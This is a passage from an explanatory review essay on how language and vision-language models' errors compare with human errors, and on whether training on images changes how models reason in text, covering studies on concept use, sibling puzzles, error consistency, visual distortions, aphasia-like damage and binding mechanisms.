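Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the initial test of whether seven models understood 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but often couldn't use the concepts they had defined. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write one, and then correctly judged that its own lines didn't rhyme. On average, the models failed 40 per cent of the time when writing examples and 40 per cent when editing them. When classifying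 examples, they got about 28 per cent of the questions wrong, which Mancoridis and colleagues report as 55 per cent because they doubled the rate so that guessing would score 100.

In a further test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether what it had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases and the reasoning model o3-mini in about 1.5 per cent, so not all language models contradict themselves as often as GPT-4o did.

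The claim about people is the weak point, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. They rely on examples of failures that they judge someone who understood the concept would avoid. In a LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, the writer objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, but doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

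Other evidence supports this objection and suggests that human misunderstandings of everyday events are not always few and predictable. Studdiford and Lupyan mention an earlier finding by Lupyan that people who can state the rule for even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd number. The soup problem is similar, since people get the cause right and the outcome wrong. If the same people had answered both the coffee and the stew problems, at least 78 per cent would have been right about the coffee and wrong about the stew.

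An experiment that compared people with models does find a difference, though it used pictures. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked 173 people and five models how much of a drawing must be red before they would call it red, then asked them to name the colours of partly coloured drawings. People followed their own rules, apart from overestimating how much was coloured. GPT-5-mini broke its rule in nearly 60 per cent of cases where the object had a typical colour. Models may therefore depart from their stated rules more than people do, although people do so too.

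### Alice's brothers and sisters

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues found that a trivial change to a problem can make a model fail almost completely. Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the question is how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, however many brothers she has.

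Nezhurina and colleagues wrote four versions of a problem about Alice's siblings, changing only the numbers, which were all 7 or below, and gave each version to GPT-4 60 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, a difference that its average of 0.48 doesn't show. The models could carry out the separate steps. When the question instead asked how many girls there were in total, which, like the original question, requires adding Alice to her sisters, the large differences between versions disappeared.

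Llama 3.1 8B scored close to zero until Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples built from the problem's template. It then got most versions right, including one with Bob in place of Alice, but still did badly on a very similar problem that mentioned both Alice and Bob. Reasoning models did better overall, though many models' scores still varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.59. All these models date from 2023 to 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

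Nezhurina and colleagues assume that adults, and arguably children, would find the problem easy. That is plausible, but people's accuracy on the different versions matters more than their average. People can also swing from near 1 to near 0 in accuracy, as the drop from coffee to stew shows. The cause of the models' swing does seem strange, though. It is easy to see why stew suggests a stove, but hard to see why a person would solve the problem with one set of small numbers and fail with another.

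### How people expect failures to spread

People make assumptions about how failures spread whenever they decide what to use a model for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these assumptions, and two of them, Vafa and Mullainathan, later worked on the potemkin experiments. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question x correctly. They then saw a model's answer to another question, x′, and could revise their estimate. If b is a person's estimate, the change is

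Δ(x | x′) = b(x | x′) − b(x)

The researchers collected 18,972 judgements about whether a model's answer to one question changed people's estimates of how it would do on another, using questions from 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no change, so people don't assume that a model that knows about television comedies can do arithmetic. Wrong answers changed people's estimates more often than right ones. People seemed to expect failure on harder questions too, particularly after errors on easy ones.

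Models don't always fail where people expect. Participants who saw a model answer an economics calculation correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model on participants' judgements, used it to estimate what people would expect of eight models, and scored how well those expectations suited each one. GPT-4 scored best if users rely on a model whenever they think success is more likely than not. If users demand 99 per cent confidence, it scored worst, at 0.379 against 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca. The gap is small, but it suggests that a more capable model can inspire more misplaced confidence.

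Other experiments suggest that people treat a model too much like a person. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to the average human choice than to what GPT-4o chose. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), when people's confidence in a model was 10 points higher after one task, their confidence at the start of the next was 3 or 4 points higher, even if the tasks were unrelated. Vafa and colleagues found narrower transfer, perhaps because their participants saw only a single answer.

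*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier experiments in which people judged a system less accurate if it made its errors on easy tasks. That judgment is sensible if the system resembles a person, because someone who fails an easy question will usually fail harder ones. It could be misleading for a model that fails the Alice problem but does well on advanced mathematics.

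### Matching errors that spread differently

The evidence of shared errors and the evidence of strange ones mostly concern different things, so they conflict less than they may seem to. Studdiford and Lupyan, Arthur, and Liu et al. compared which questions people and models get wrong and, in the school tests, which wrong answers they choose. Mancoridis et al. and Nezhurina et al. asked whether success on one question predicts success on a related one.

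In a hypothetical test, 100 people each answer ten questions about haikus, and a model answers the same questions 100 times. Thirty of the people misunderstand haikus completely and fail every question, while the other 70 get everything right. The model fails each question 30 per cent of the time, at random.

| | Accuracy on every question | Chance of failing a second question after failing one |
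|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 100% |
| Model | 70% | 30% |

People and the model have the same accuracy on each question, so comparing their averages would show no difference. But we can learn a great deal about a person from one wrong answer, and almost nothing about what the model will do next from one of its own.

Real people fall somewhere between these extremes, as their answers about coffee and stew show. The two groups of studies disagree about whether people ever define a concept correctly and then misuse it, and the evidence on that point favours Studdiford and Lupyan. It is still unclear whether models do this more often than people on written tasks, because none of these experiments measured both on the same concepts.

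Of the seven models, the four that accept images misused concepts they had defined about as often as the three text-only models did. The models that accept images failed an average of 41 per cent of the time when writing examples and 40 per cent when editing them, compared with 40 and 41 per cent for the text-only models. However, the models differ in many other ways, and pictures should help less with rhyme schemes and game theory than with some other concepts.

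## Errors of models that take in images, compared with human errors

Most of the shared errors so far came from questions posed in words. If training on images leads a model to make human-like mistakes on any task, it should do so when the model has to recognise what is in a picture.

### Distorted photographs

Blur and noise are no longer good tests of whether a model can recognise objects in unfamiliar conditions, because models now train on web images, many of which are blurry or noisy. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that should be out of distribution even for these models. One covers the photograph with small patches from other pictures, and another redraws it as short vertical lines. Nineteen people saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or boat.

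People averaged 47.0 per cent, and the best participant scored 55.2 per cent. The best model scored 67.5 per cent, and GPT-4o was close to the best participant at 54.1 per cent. But the models' errors overlapped only partly with people's. Error consistency (κ) ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 according to the chart caption, or from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models do well by using methods that people don't. At the strongest setting, the patches hide over 90 per cent of the object, and some models still name it, probably from small visible parts of the background. A boat is usually on water, so this shortcut often works.

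The κ values are hard to judge on their own, though. No two participants saw the same image, so we can't tell how well people would have agreed with one another.

### What limits κ

A model that is more accurate than people can't share all their errors, which puts a ceiling on κ. If a and b are the two accuracies, the most that two observers can agree is 1 − |a − b|. With p_e as the agreement expected by chance, the largest possible value is

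κ_max = (1 − |a − b| − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

For a person who gets 80 per cent right, this gives:

| Model's accuracy | Largest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

κ can fall as a model improves, even if the model misses only images that people miss too. For the best model on LAION-C, the highest possible κ is about 0.6 if we pool all the images.

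Even when a person and a model are equally accurate, κ is unreliable if both accuracies are close to 100 per cent. Suppose each misses 2 images out of 100. κ is 0.49 if they share one error and −0.02 if they share none, so a single image can change it by about 0.5.

κ is noisy even when accuracies are moderate. Klein and colleagues calculate that its 95 per cent confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials, roughly the gap between people and machines in one well-known benchmark. They recommend at least 1,000 trials, with accuracy around 75 per cent and no higher than 90. When they reanalysed that benchmark, which covers 52 models, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than models were with people, but many of the differences between models could not be distinguished from noise.

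They also reanalysed Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to human brains and behaviour. For error consistency, only first place was clear, and it went to a version of CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures. Any other model in the top ten could have been second.

### Learning to see with captions

CLIP's success suggests that language might make a vision system's errors more human. But CLIP also trained on far more varied images than most of its competitors, which could have had the same effect.

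In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared a wider range of systems. They tested 15 image encoders, some trained with captions and some without, and 30 models that answer in words. The main task was to assign black silhouettes to one of 16 categories, which tests whether a system can recognise a whole object from its outline, without colour or texture. Human agreement is known here because ten people had already classified the same 80 silhouettes for an earlier experiment. The average κ between two people was 0.489, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812.

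Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people on average, but only four of those reached the human level of κ.

| System | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| CLIP, trained with captions | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 80.0% | 0.441 |
| SigLIP, trained with captions | 83.8% | 0.365 |
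| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |

Athreya and Malladi also correlated whether a model got each silhouette right with the share of people who did. The correlation was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.53 for SigLIP, the most accurate of the encoders. SigLIP therefore got many silhouettes right that people often got wrong, and missed some that people usually recognised.

Claude's training in language doesn't seem to explain this contrast by itself, because SigLIP was trained with language too. The four encoders trained with captions had κ values from 0.216 to 0.453, close to the range of 0.172 to 0.441 for the five self-supervised encoders, which learned without human labels. Training with captions seems neither necessary nor sufficient for fairly humanlike errors.

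Training on more text might have a larger effect, since Claude learned from much more of it than a caption-trained encoder does. But Claude Opus 4.7 presumably did too, and it scored 0.329. Anthropic hasn't disclosed enough about the two models to establish what changed between them. Little may have changed, and some of the drop could be noise, since 80 silhouettes is far fewer than the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend.

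Captions may matter more when the task depends on what kind of thing an object is. In another test, the models picked the odd one out of three objects. CLIP matched people's usual choice 49.8 per cent of the time, more than any other encoder, while DINOv2 matched it 43.2 per cent of the time. This makes sense because captions name kinds of things, and people often group objects by kind. DINOv2 did best when the task was to pick the odd colour out of three.

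A model's resemblance to people on one of these tasks did not reliably predict its resemblance on the others. Claude Opus 4.6 made the most humanlike errors on silhouettes, but it chose the same odd object as people only 40.4 per cent of the time. Always choosing the object in the same position would have matched people's choices 39 per cent of the time.

### Blurring the picture

Blurring the images given to a model can make its errors more like human errors, without retraining. Before 2026, one of the best matches to human errors came from Imagen, a Google system built to generate pictures, and some researchers thought this was because it had learned to generate them. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail and could be a simpler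 explanation. They blurred the test images for a large open version of CLIP and left its parameters unchanged. The people in the comparison had seen the sharp versions for a fifth of a second each.

| | CLIP, sharp images | CLIP, blurred images | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ with people | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Choices that follow shape over texture | 60% | 96% | 96% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 72% | 72% |

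The middle row gives results for pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. It counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture.

Lower accuracy alone can't explain why blurring raised κ. Blurring brought the model's accuracy down six percentage points, to the human level, and κ can go higher when accuracies match. But if the additional failures had fallen on random images, κ would have dropped to roughly 0.24. For it to rise, they had to fall mostly on images that people also found hard.

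Wolff and colleagues think the blur works because it imitates the human eye. The eye's optics and the early stages of visual processing lose fine detail, particularly in a brief glimpse. The blur that gave the highest κ was also about the amount that best matched published measurements of this loss. When the researchers used those measurements directly as a filter, κ was 0.365, almost as high. An algorithm they used to search for the best filter also found one that mostly removed fine detail.

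If this explanation is right, part of the human pattern of errors on these pictures comes from what information gets through the eye, and has little to do with what people understand about cats or boats. This matters for the grounding hypothesis because the model's errors became more like human errors without any new contact with the world. The eye is part of the body, so in one sense this is an effect of having a body. But the eye produces it by removing information, whereas the usual argument for grounding is that perception supplies information that text leaves out.

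The result applies only to brief glimpses. People who look for longer make fewer mistakes and move their eyes around the picture, and Wolff and colleagues didn't test whether blurring would still help then.

### Charts, viewpoints and crowded scenes

Reading a chart requires recognising what is in it, knowing the conventions and often doing some arithmetic. Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, gave eight models 851 questions from six tests of this skill, and compared the models' share of right answers on each question with people's. To find out how high the correlation between models and people could go, they split the human participants into random halves and correlated the halves' results. This noise ceiling was between 0.89 and 1.00, depending on the test.

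Every model fell well short of it. The best, GPT-4V, had correlations with people of 0.21 to 0.55 when invalid answers counted as wrong. It somewhat resembled people at a coarser level, doing better on the types of task that people found easier, such as reading off a single value, but within those types it got different questions wrong than people did.

Some of the mismatch had little to do with reading charts, since one model, LLaVA 1.6, gave an answer in the required form only 32 per cent of the time. All eight models are also now old. Verma and colleagues note that newer models such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 can solve many complex chart problems, but that only a careful comparison with people could show whether they solve them as people do.

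An effect of the body seems more likely to appear with words like "this" and "that", since the right choice depends on where the speaker is. In Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, 360 people saw a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with four objects on it. They took the part of one child and had to choose the right thing to say, for example "I prefer this one" or "You prefer that one". Other versions called for "mine" and "yours", or for the name of the object.

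People found naming objects easiest, "mine" and "yours" harder, and "this" and "that" hardest. Five of the seven models had the same order of difficulty.

| | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Mine" or "yours" | 93% | 85.7% (Llama 4 Scout) |
| "This one" or "that one" | 83% | 70.2% (GPT-4o) |

Almost any system would find these tasks harder in the same order, so models and people needn't think alike to share it. Naming an object only requires recognising it. Choosing "mine" also requires keeping track of who is speaking, and choosing "this one" requires working out what is near that person as well. The widening gap between models and people is more interesting, because we would expect it if people benefit from a lifetime of being somewhere in particular. Step-by-step instructions brought the models close to people on "mine" and "yours", but left them far behind on "this" and "that".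 However, people still got about one in six of these wrong despite having bodies. The models also saw somewhat different pictures, with the target marked by a green square, and were told in the prompt who was speaking.

The newest models make almost too few errors in describing scenes to compare with human errors. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 200 images, half of them film stills of complicated social situations. The early models missed objects, misidentified them, or mentioned things that weren't there. The latest models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost none of these errors, and their descriptions were about as good as the best human ones.

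A different method can compare models with people even when both are nearly always right. Murlidaran and Eckstein covered a third of each image at a time and measured how much the description changed. If covering the left side ruins a person's description but covering the right side ruins the model's, the two are relying on different parts of the scene. Even the latest models still differed from people in this way on some images. The measure is rough because it uses only three positions per image, but it suggests that a model can give a human-quality answer but would probably fail for different reasons when part of the scene is hidden.

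### Naming pictures after damage

People with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, may know what a picture shows and still say the wrong word. For a picture of a cat, they may say "dog", which suggests trouble choosing a word by its meaning, or "mat", which suggests trouble with the word's sound. In a widely used theory, choosing a word by its meaning and finding its sounds are two stages of producing it.

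Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested this theory in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, using a vision-language model, which chooses among words but never has to pronounce them. If the theory is right, a damaged model should make the meaning errors on the same pictures as patients do, but not the sound errors. They added random noise to the parameters of LLaVA 1.6, had it name 175 pictures from a clinical test, and repeated this with different layers and amounts of noise, for about 37 million attempts. They then compared the model with 88 patients by calculating, for each type of response, a correlation that measures how much the model and patients tended to produce it on the same pictures.

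| Response | Correlation across pictures |
|---|---|
| Correct name | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 |
| No response | 0.42 |
| Word related in both meaning and sound, such as "rat" for "cat" | 0.41 |
| Nonword that sounds like the name | 0.35 |
| Word related in meaning, such as "dog" | 0.32 |
| Word related in sound, such as "mat" | 0.11 |
| Invented word unlike the name | 0.08 |

The last two correlations are too small to distinguish from zero. The undamaged model's accuracy was only weakly related to the patients' (0.13), so the resemblance depended on the damage.

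The patients and the model were more alike in which pictures they had difficulty naming than in the types of error they made. On the hardest pictures, patients mostly produced nonwords or words that sounded like the right one, while the model usually gave no response or an invented word that didn't resemble the name. When Yang and colleagues excluded cases of no response, the patients' most common type of error on a picture never matched the model's.

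LLaVA's lack of a speech system may well be why its sound-related errors, such as "mat" for "cat", don't match those of patients. LLaVA builds its answers from pieces of written words, which reflect how often letters occur together and have little connection to sound. We therefore wouldn't expect it to confuse "cat" with "mat" on the same pictures as a patient. Rarity doesn't explain the mismatch, because errors like "mat" were more than twice as common as errors like "dog", which did match. The effect of word length also fits this explanation. When the names were longer, patients and LLaVA were more alike in which pictures were hard for them, but their types of error differed more, as we would expect if each extra syllable gives a patient another chance to make a speech error.

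The nonwords are a problem for this account, because they also involve sound yet matched at 0.35. Yang and colleagues suggest that a picture with a weak link to its meaning produces garbled output in both the patients and the model, through different mechanisms. They may be right, but they had made no firm prediction about nonwords, and the theory could have accommodated either result. It is also unclear how well any model could have predicted the sound errors, since that depends on whether different patients make them on the same pictures. The model's own results barely changed from one set of random noise to another, but this is not evidence of consistency between patients. Adding noise to a layer of a network is also quite unlike a stroke, which destroys tissue in one region of the brain.

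Even if the explanation is right, the model lacks knowledge of how words sound, which more photographs of cats wouldn't supply. Yang and colleagues propose adding a component trained on speech and damaging the model again. If the model then made errors like "mat" on the same pictures as the patients did, the missing speech system would be the likely cause of the earlier difference, since the rest of the model could stay the same.

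## One language model before and after training on images

Yang and colleagues proposed adding a speech component to a model and leaving the rest unchanged. Researchers have already run similar experiments with vision. They take matched models, usually a text model and the same model after further training on images, and ask both the same questions in words.

Comparing a language model before and after training on images is the most direct test of the grounding hypothesis so far. The two versions share most of their architecture and all of the text model's earlier training, so those shared features can't explain why their answers differ. But something other than the images could still cause the difference, because the extra training often includes ordinary text and longer inputs, and the developer may have post-trained the two versions differently.

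### Finding one fact in a long list

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) gave three generations of Qwen models lists of invented facts. A list might include "Orange is liked by John" and "John lives in Mumbai", and the model had to say where the person who likes oranges lives. The image-trained versions did better, especially on long lists. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B got 62.6 per cent right and the image-trained Qwen3-VL-8B got 76.0 per cent.

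To look for the cause, Buzeta and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on a similar puzzle with two lists. One list pairs colours with shapes (red circle, green triangle). The other pairs shapes with items (the circle is item A, the triangle is item B). Given "red", the model should answer "item A". After training on lists of up to eight colour–shape pairs, it answered perfectly at those lengths but got only 37.2 per cent right on longer lists.

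They then replaced the colour–shape list with pictures of the coloured shapes, leaving the second list and the question in words. They trained the model on these, then on text again, still with no more than eight pairs. Its accuracy on longer text lists was then 69.5 per cent.

A picture takes up about 196 tokens, so the model might have improved just by getting used to longer inputs. As a control, Buzeta and colleagues inserted 100 meaningless tokens between the pairs in the text list and blocked the model from attending to them.

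| Training, always with at most eight pairs | Accuracy on longer text lists |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with noise tokens | 57.5% |
| Images, then text | 69.5% |
| Images, then text with noise tokens | 83.6% |

Longer inputs therefore seem to explain some of the improvement but not all of it.

### Binding by position and by content

Binding means linking things that belong together, such as "red" and "circle". A model can do this directly, by representing the circle as red, or by position. If it binds by position, it registers separately that red is in the first pair and that the circle is in the first pair, then matches the colour to the shape in the same place. This shortcut works for eight pairs, but a model that has never seen a twentieth pair may have no reliable way to mark the twentieth place.

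If the model binds by content, its internal state for "circle" takes on the information "red", and the length of the list matters much less. In one version of this method, item A then picks up "red" from the circle, and the model looks for the item marked red.

Both methods give the same answers on short lists, so telling them apart requires changing the model's internal activity. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) devised such a test in *Mixing Mechanisms*. Suppose a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and is asked what Tim loves. In a separate run, it reads that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and is asked what Ann loves. The experimenter copies the activity at the last token of the second run into the first run, lets the first run finish, and uses its answer to work out what the copied activity contained.

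| What the copied activity contains | Answer in the first run |
|---|---|
| The place of the pair (second) | Jam |
| The name to look up (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

Buzeta and colleagues applied this test to their small models. The four models trained only on text all bound by position. The image-trained models bound by content with each of the three image encoders tested. With noise tokens alone, the model still bound mostly by position.

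Training on images clearly changed how the model's failures generalise. When the model had been trained only on text, its failure on one long list predicted failures on other long lists, whatever colours and shapes they contained. The image training removed much of that failure.

In released models the change is smaller, because ordinary text already teaches them some binding by content. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a mixture of methods in nine text-only models. With 20 pairs, the models relied on position mostly near the beginning and end of the list. Buzeta and colleagues measured the ratio of content to position in the Qwen pairs, and it was higher in the image-trained version each time:

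| Generation | Text model | Image-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

Training on long documents, rather than on images, could have caused this change. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the text model's last pretraining stage used texts of up to 32,768 tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes further training on about a trillion tokens at that length and 100 billion at 262,144, with a larger share of text to improve the reading of long documents. A list of 400 short facts is only a few thousand tokens long, so both models had been trained on longer inputs, but Qwen3-VL had far more training in finding information in them.

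### Pictures or just a different arrangement

Buzeta and colleagues argue that the small model improved because pictures have no fixed order. A red circle can appear anywhere, and its location doesn't affect the answer, so binding by position stops working. The model has to match content instead, and it keeps doing so when given text again. They don't claim that it improved because it learned what red looks like.

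One detail of the training supports them. The pictures showed only 8 colours and 13 shapes, while the final text tests drew on 216 of each. Accuracy rose even though most of the words in those tests had never appeared with a picture. A connection between the word "red" and the sight of red can't directly explain better answers about a colour that never appeared in the pictures.

But their explanation seems incomplete. They had already shuffled the text lists, so a pair's place in the list didn't affect the answer in text either. Position was useful in text because each colour was next to its shape, and in a picture the colour and shape are in the same place. It may matter more that the image encoder puts colour and shape into the same vector. The model would then receive "red circle" as a unit and could learn to work with such units.

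The order of training is a more serious problem. Image training began from the model that had already trained with noise tokens, so the fair baseline for 69.5 per cent is 57.5 rather than 37.2. The standard errors are 3.3 and 6.8 points, so chance could plausibly explain the 12-point gap. The gap between 57.5 and 83.6 is more convincing, because both models finished with noise training.

Before and during image training, the model was also trained on an easier task, naming the shape that went with a given colour. A model that binds by position doesn't represent this link between colour and shape. None of the text-only models in the comparison were trained on this task, so it might have caused part of the change in method. A better control would be a text-only model trained with the same easier task, noise and number of extra steps.

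Separating the effect of perception from the effect of arrangement would take four versions of the image training. Two would use real pictures, and two would use arbitrary codes, which are random vectors that stand for the colours and shapes without resembling them, spread over as many tokens as a picture. In each pair, one version would present objects in a fixed order and the other would place them anywhere.

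| | Objects in a fixed order | Objects anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures | Improvement if perception matters | Improvement in either case |
| Arbitrary codes | No improvement in either case | Improvement if arrangement matters |

If the codes worked as well as pictures, Buzeta and colleagues would have found a useful effect of image training that has little to do with grounding.

### Counting shapes from drawing code

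If training on images taught a model to picture what it reads, the training should help most with problems that a picture makes easy. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) designed such a task in *A Failure of Imagination*. The model is given a short program that draws lines between stated coordinates, and must count the rectangles and the trapeziums the program would draw. The lines come in random order, so the sides of one shape may be far apart in the code. An answer is marked correct only if both counts are correct.

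Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, the image-trained counterparts of Qwen2.5 and Mistral NeMo, did far better when they could see the finished drawing. With only the code, they did about as badly as the text-only models, with or without worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning did help the largest model count the shapes, which it could do by following lines until they closed a loop. The models remained poor at telling a rectangle from a trapezium, which requires some estimate of the angles.

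Singh and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that test what information a model's internal activity contains. The probes recovered the number of each shape about equally well from both models in a pair. The image-trained models' activity while reading code was also no easier to match with an image encoder's activity for the same drawing than their counterparts' activity was. So image training had apparently not made the models' processing of text more visual.

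A different kind of training did help. Singh and colleagues made two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They gave one copy the drawing and kept its weights fixed, and they trained the other, which received only the code, to reproduce the internal state that the drawing produced in the first. This training included neither the counting question nor the right answers. The trained copy then usually counted better than both the original text model and the original image-trained model. It was trained on drawings with at most four shapes and still did better with up to eight, though the gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples.

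Singh and colleagues didn't train another copy on the same code without the picture states, so some of the gain may come from practice with drawing code. Still, their training is closer to grounding than ordinary image training, because it links the model's response to a text with its response to the thing the text describes. The gain also suggests that the original result wasn't the best the model could do. Pictures contained information that could improve its answers about code, but that ordinary image training hadn't made available.

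### Using knowledge of categories

Image training seems to help models answer questions about what kind of thing something is. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven matched pairs of models on questions about written descriptions of scenes. A description might mention a dog on a yellow surfboard, and the question might ask whether there are any mammals. The model scored a point only if it also answered correctly when the question named each of four wrong categories, such as fruit.

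The image-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs. Memorised answers don't explain this, because most of the image-trained models did little better than chance when given the questions without the descriptions.

When Qin and colleagues asked the models directly about categories, such as whether a cat is a feline, the two models in most pairs were similarly accurate, so the image-trained models probably didn't do better because they knew more about categories. The relations among the models' representations of individual words also barely changed, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between the two models in a pair. The difference appeared only when the models processed a whole question. Internal states for questions with a right category were easier to separate from those for questions with a wrong one in Qwen2.5-VL than in Qwen2.5. Qin and colleagues conclude that image training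 improves how a model uses knowledge it already has.

This resembles the abstract noun and car wash cases, where models often had the relevant information but failed to use it. The training may have helped by giving the model practice at answering questions about what a scene contains, rather than by showing it pictures. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists questions about images among the training data, along with plain text.

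Qin and colleagues offer some evidence that appearance matters. On categories where the image-trained Qwen2.5-VL beat its text-only partner, its accuracy rose with how much an item looks like the other members of its category. A horse, for example, looks much like other equines, while a dog doesn't look much like most other animals. The slope was 0.52 (standard error 0.19) for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.23 (standard error 0.17) for the text-only model. The second slope is not distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two may be due to chance. Qin and colleagues also say that their analyses aren't causal evidence.

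### Training with the pictures blanked out

*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, late 2026) comes much closer than any of these comparisons of released models to separating the effect of the pictures from that of the rest of the image training. The team trained pairs of models from scratch on ordinary text and on web pages and captions with images. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received a blank token in place of every piece of an image. Both received the same text in the same order, with the same input length and number of training steps. An earlier paper from the team, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), had found that adding images and captions to a fixed amount of text improved answers to written questions about mazes and maps, but it couldn't separate the effect of the images from that of their captions.

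Training on images barely changed how well the models predicted ordinary text, with an average difference of 0.006 per cent across model sizes and amounts of training. Average scores on 15 language tests were also similar.

On written questions about space, by contrast, the largest model scored 44.25 per cent with images and 39.87 per cent without. The advantage lasted only for some kinds of question. Averaged over the course of training, it was 2.9 points for locating objects, 3.0 for following routes and 5.2 for planning how to stack blocks. For geometry, spatial relations and everyday physical knowledge, it was within 0.6 points of zero.

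The stacking problems also show a change in the kind of failure. The model had to write a full sequence of moves that would build a tower. Wu and colleagues checked four attempts at each of 491 problems:

| Outcome | Trained with images | Trained with blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Built the tower | 27.6% | 21.0% |
| Made only legal moves but didn't finish | 26.6% | 57.1% |
| Tried an illegal move | 44.9% | 21.7% |

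The model trained with blanks usually stopped too early. The model trained with images finished more towers, but it also tried twice as many illegal moves, often picking up a block that had another on top of it. Anyone who has played with blocks would be unlikely to plan that move, so the images changed the errors but didn't obviously make them more human. Part of the increase may come from longer plans, which have more steps that could be wrong.

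This is the best evidence that pictures themselves can affect answers to questions in words, but it has two main limits. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs, and the advantage was only about 1.2 points at two of the middle sizes. The model with blanks also had to predict captions for pictures it couldn't see, which might have taught it to guess. Training another model on the same pictures with their pieces scrambled would test whether the spatial gains depend on seeing where things are.

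### Removing a direction from the model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for traces of visual training inside models as they answer written questions. They averaged a model's representations of text and of images, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the model's internal state, they replaced h with

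h′ = h − (h · v) v

which removes whatever part of the state lies along v. In most of the ten models they then removed all of it, and in some only a part.

In Chameleon-7B, a model from Meta that takes text and images, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Accuracy on logical expressions such as "not true or false" rose by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had as selective an effect.

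Zhang and colleagues argue that visual training created this dependence, because removing the same direction from the text-only LLaMA-7B lowered its score on the steps task by only 2.0 points. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch on text and images together, so it isn't LLaMA with images added. A direction from one model may not represent anything in the other, in which case removing it should do little harm.

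The Qwen models are a better comparison, and their results suggest the opposite. Removing Qwen2.5-VL's direction from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B hurt performance on the spatial task by 18.5 points more than on the control task. Much of the dependence therefore existed before the image training, although Zhang and colleagues find that in Qwen3 the image training made the effect more selective.

It is also unclear how spatial the direction is. In Qwen3-VL-32B, removing it cut accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 89.3 to 4.0 per cent, but raised accuracy on the steps task by 39.3 points. Zhang and colleagues also found that long tasks with no spatial content partly depend on it. Their experiment can show what a model uses to answer a question, but not whether a model without visual training would make different errors.

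### Why some tasks improve and others don't

Buzeta et al., Singh et al. and Qin et al. all compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training on images, and only Singh et al. found no benefit. The choice of model therefore can't fully explain the different results, which are probably due to differences in the tasks.

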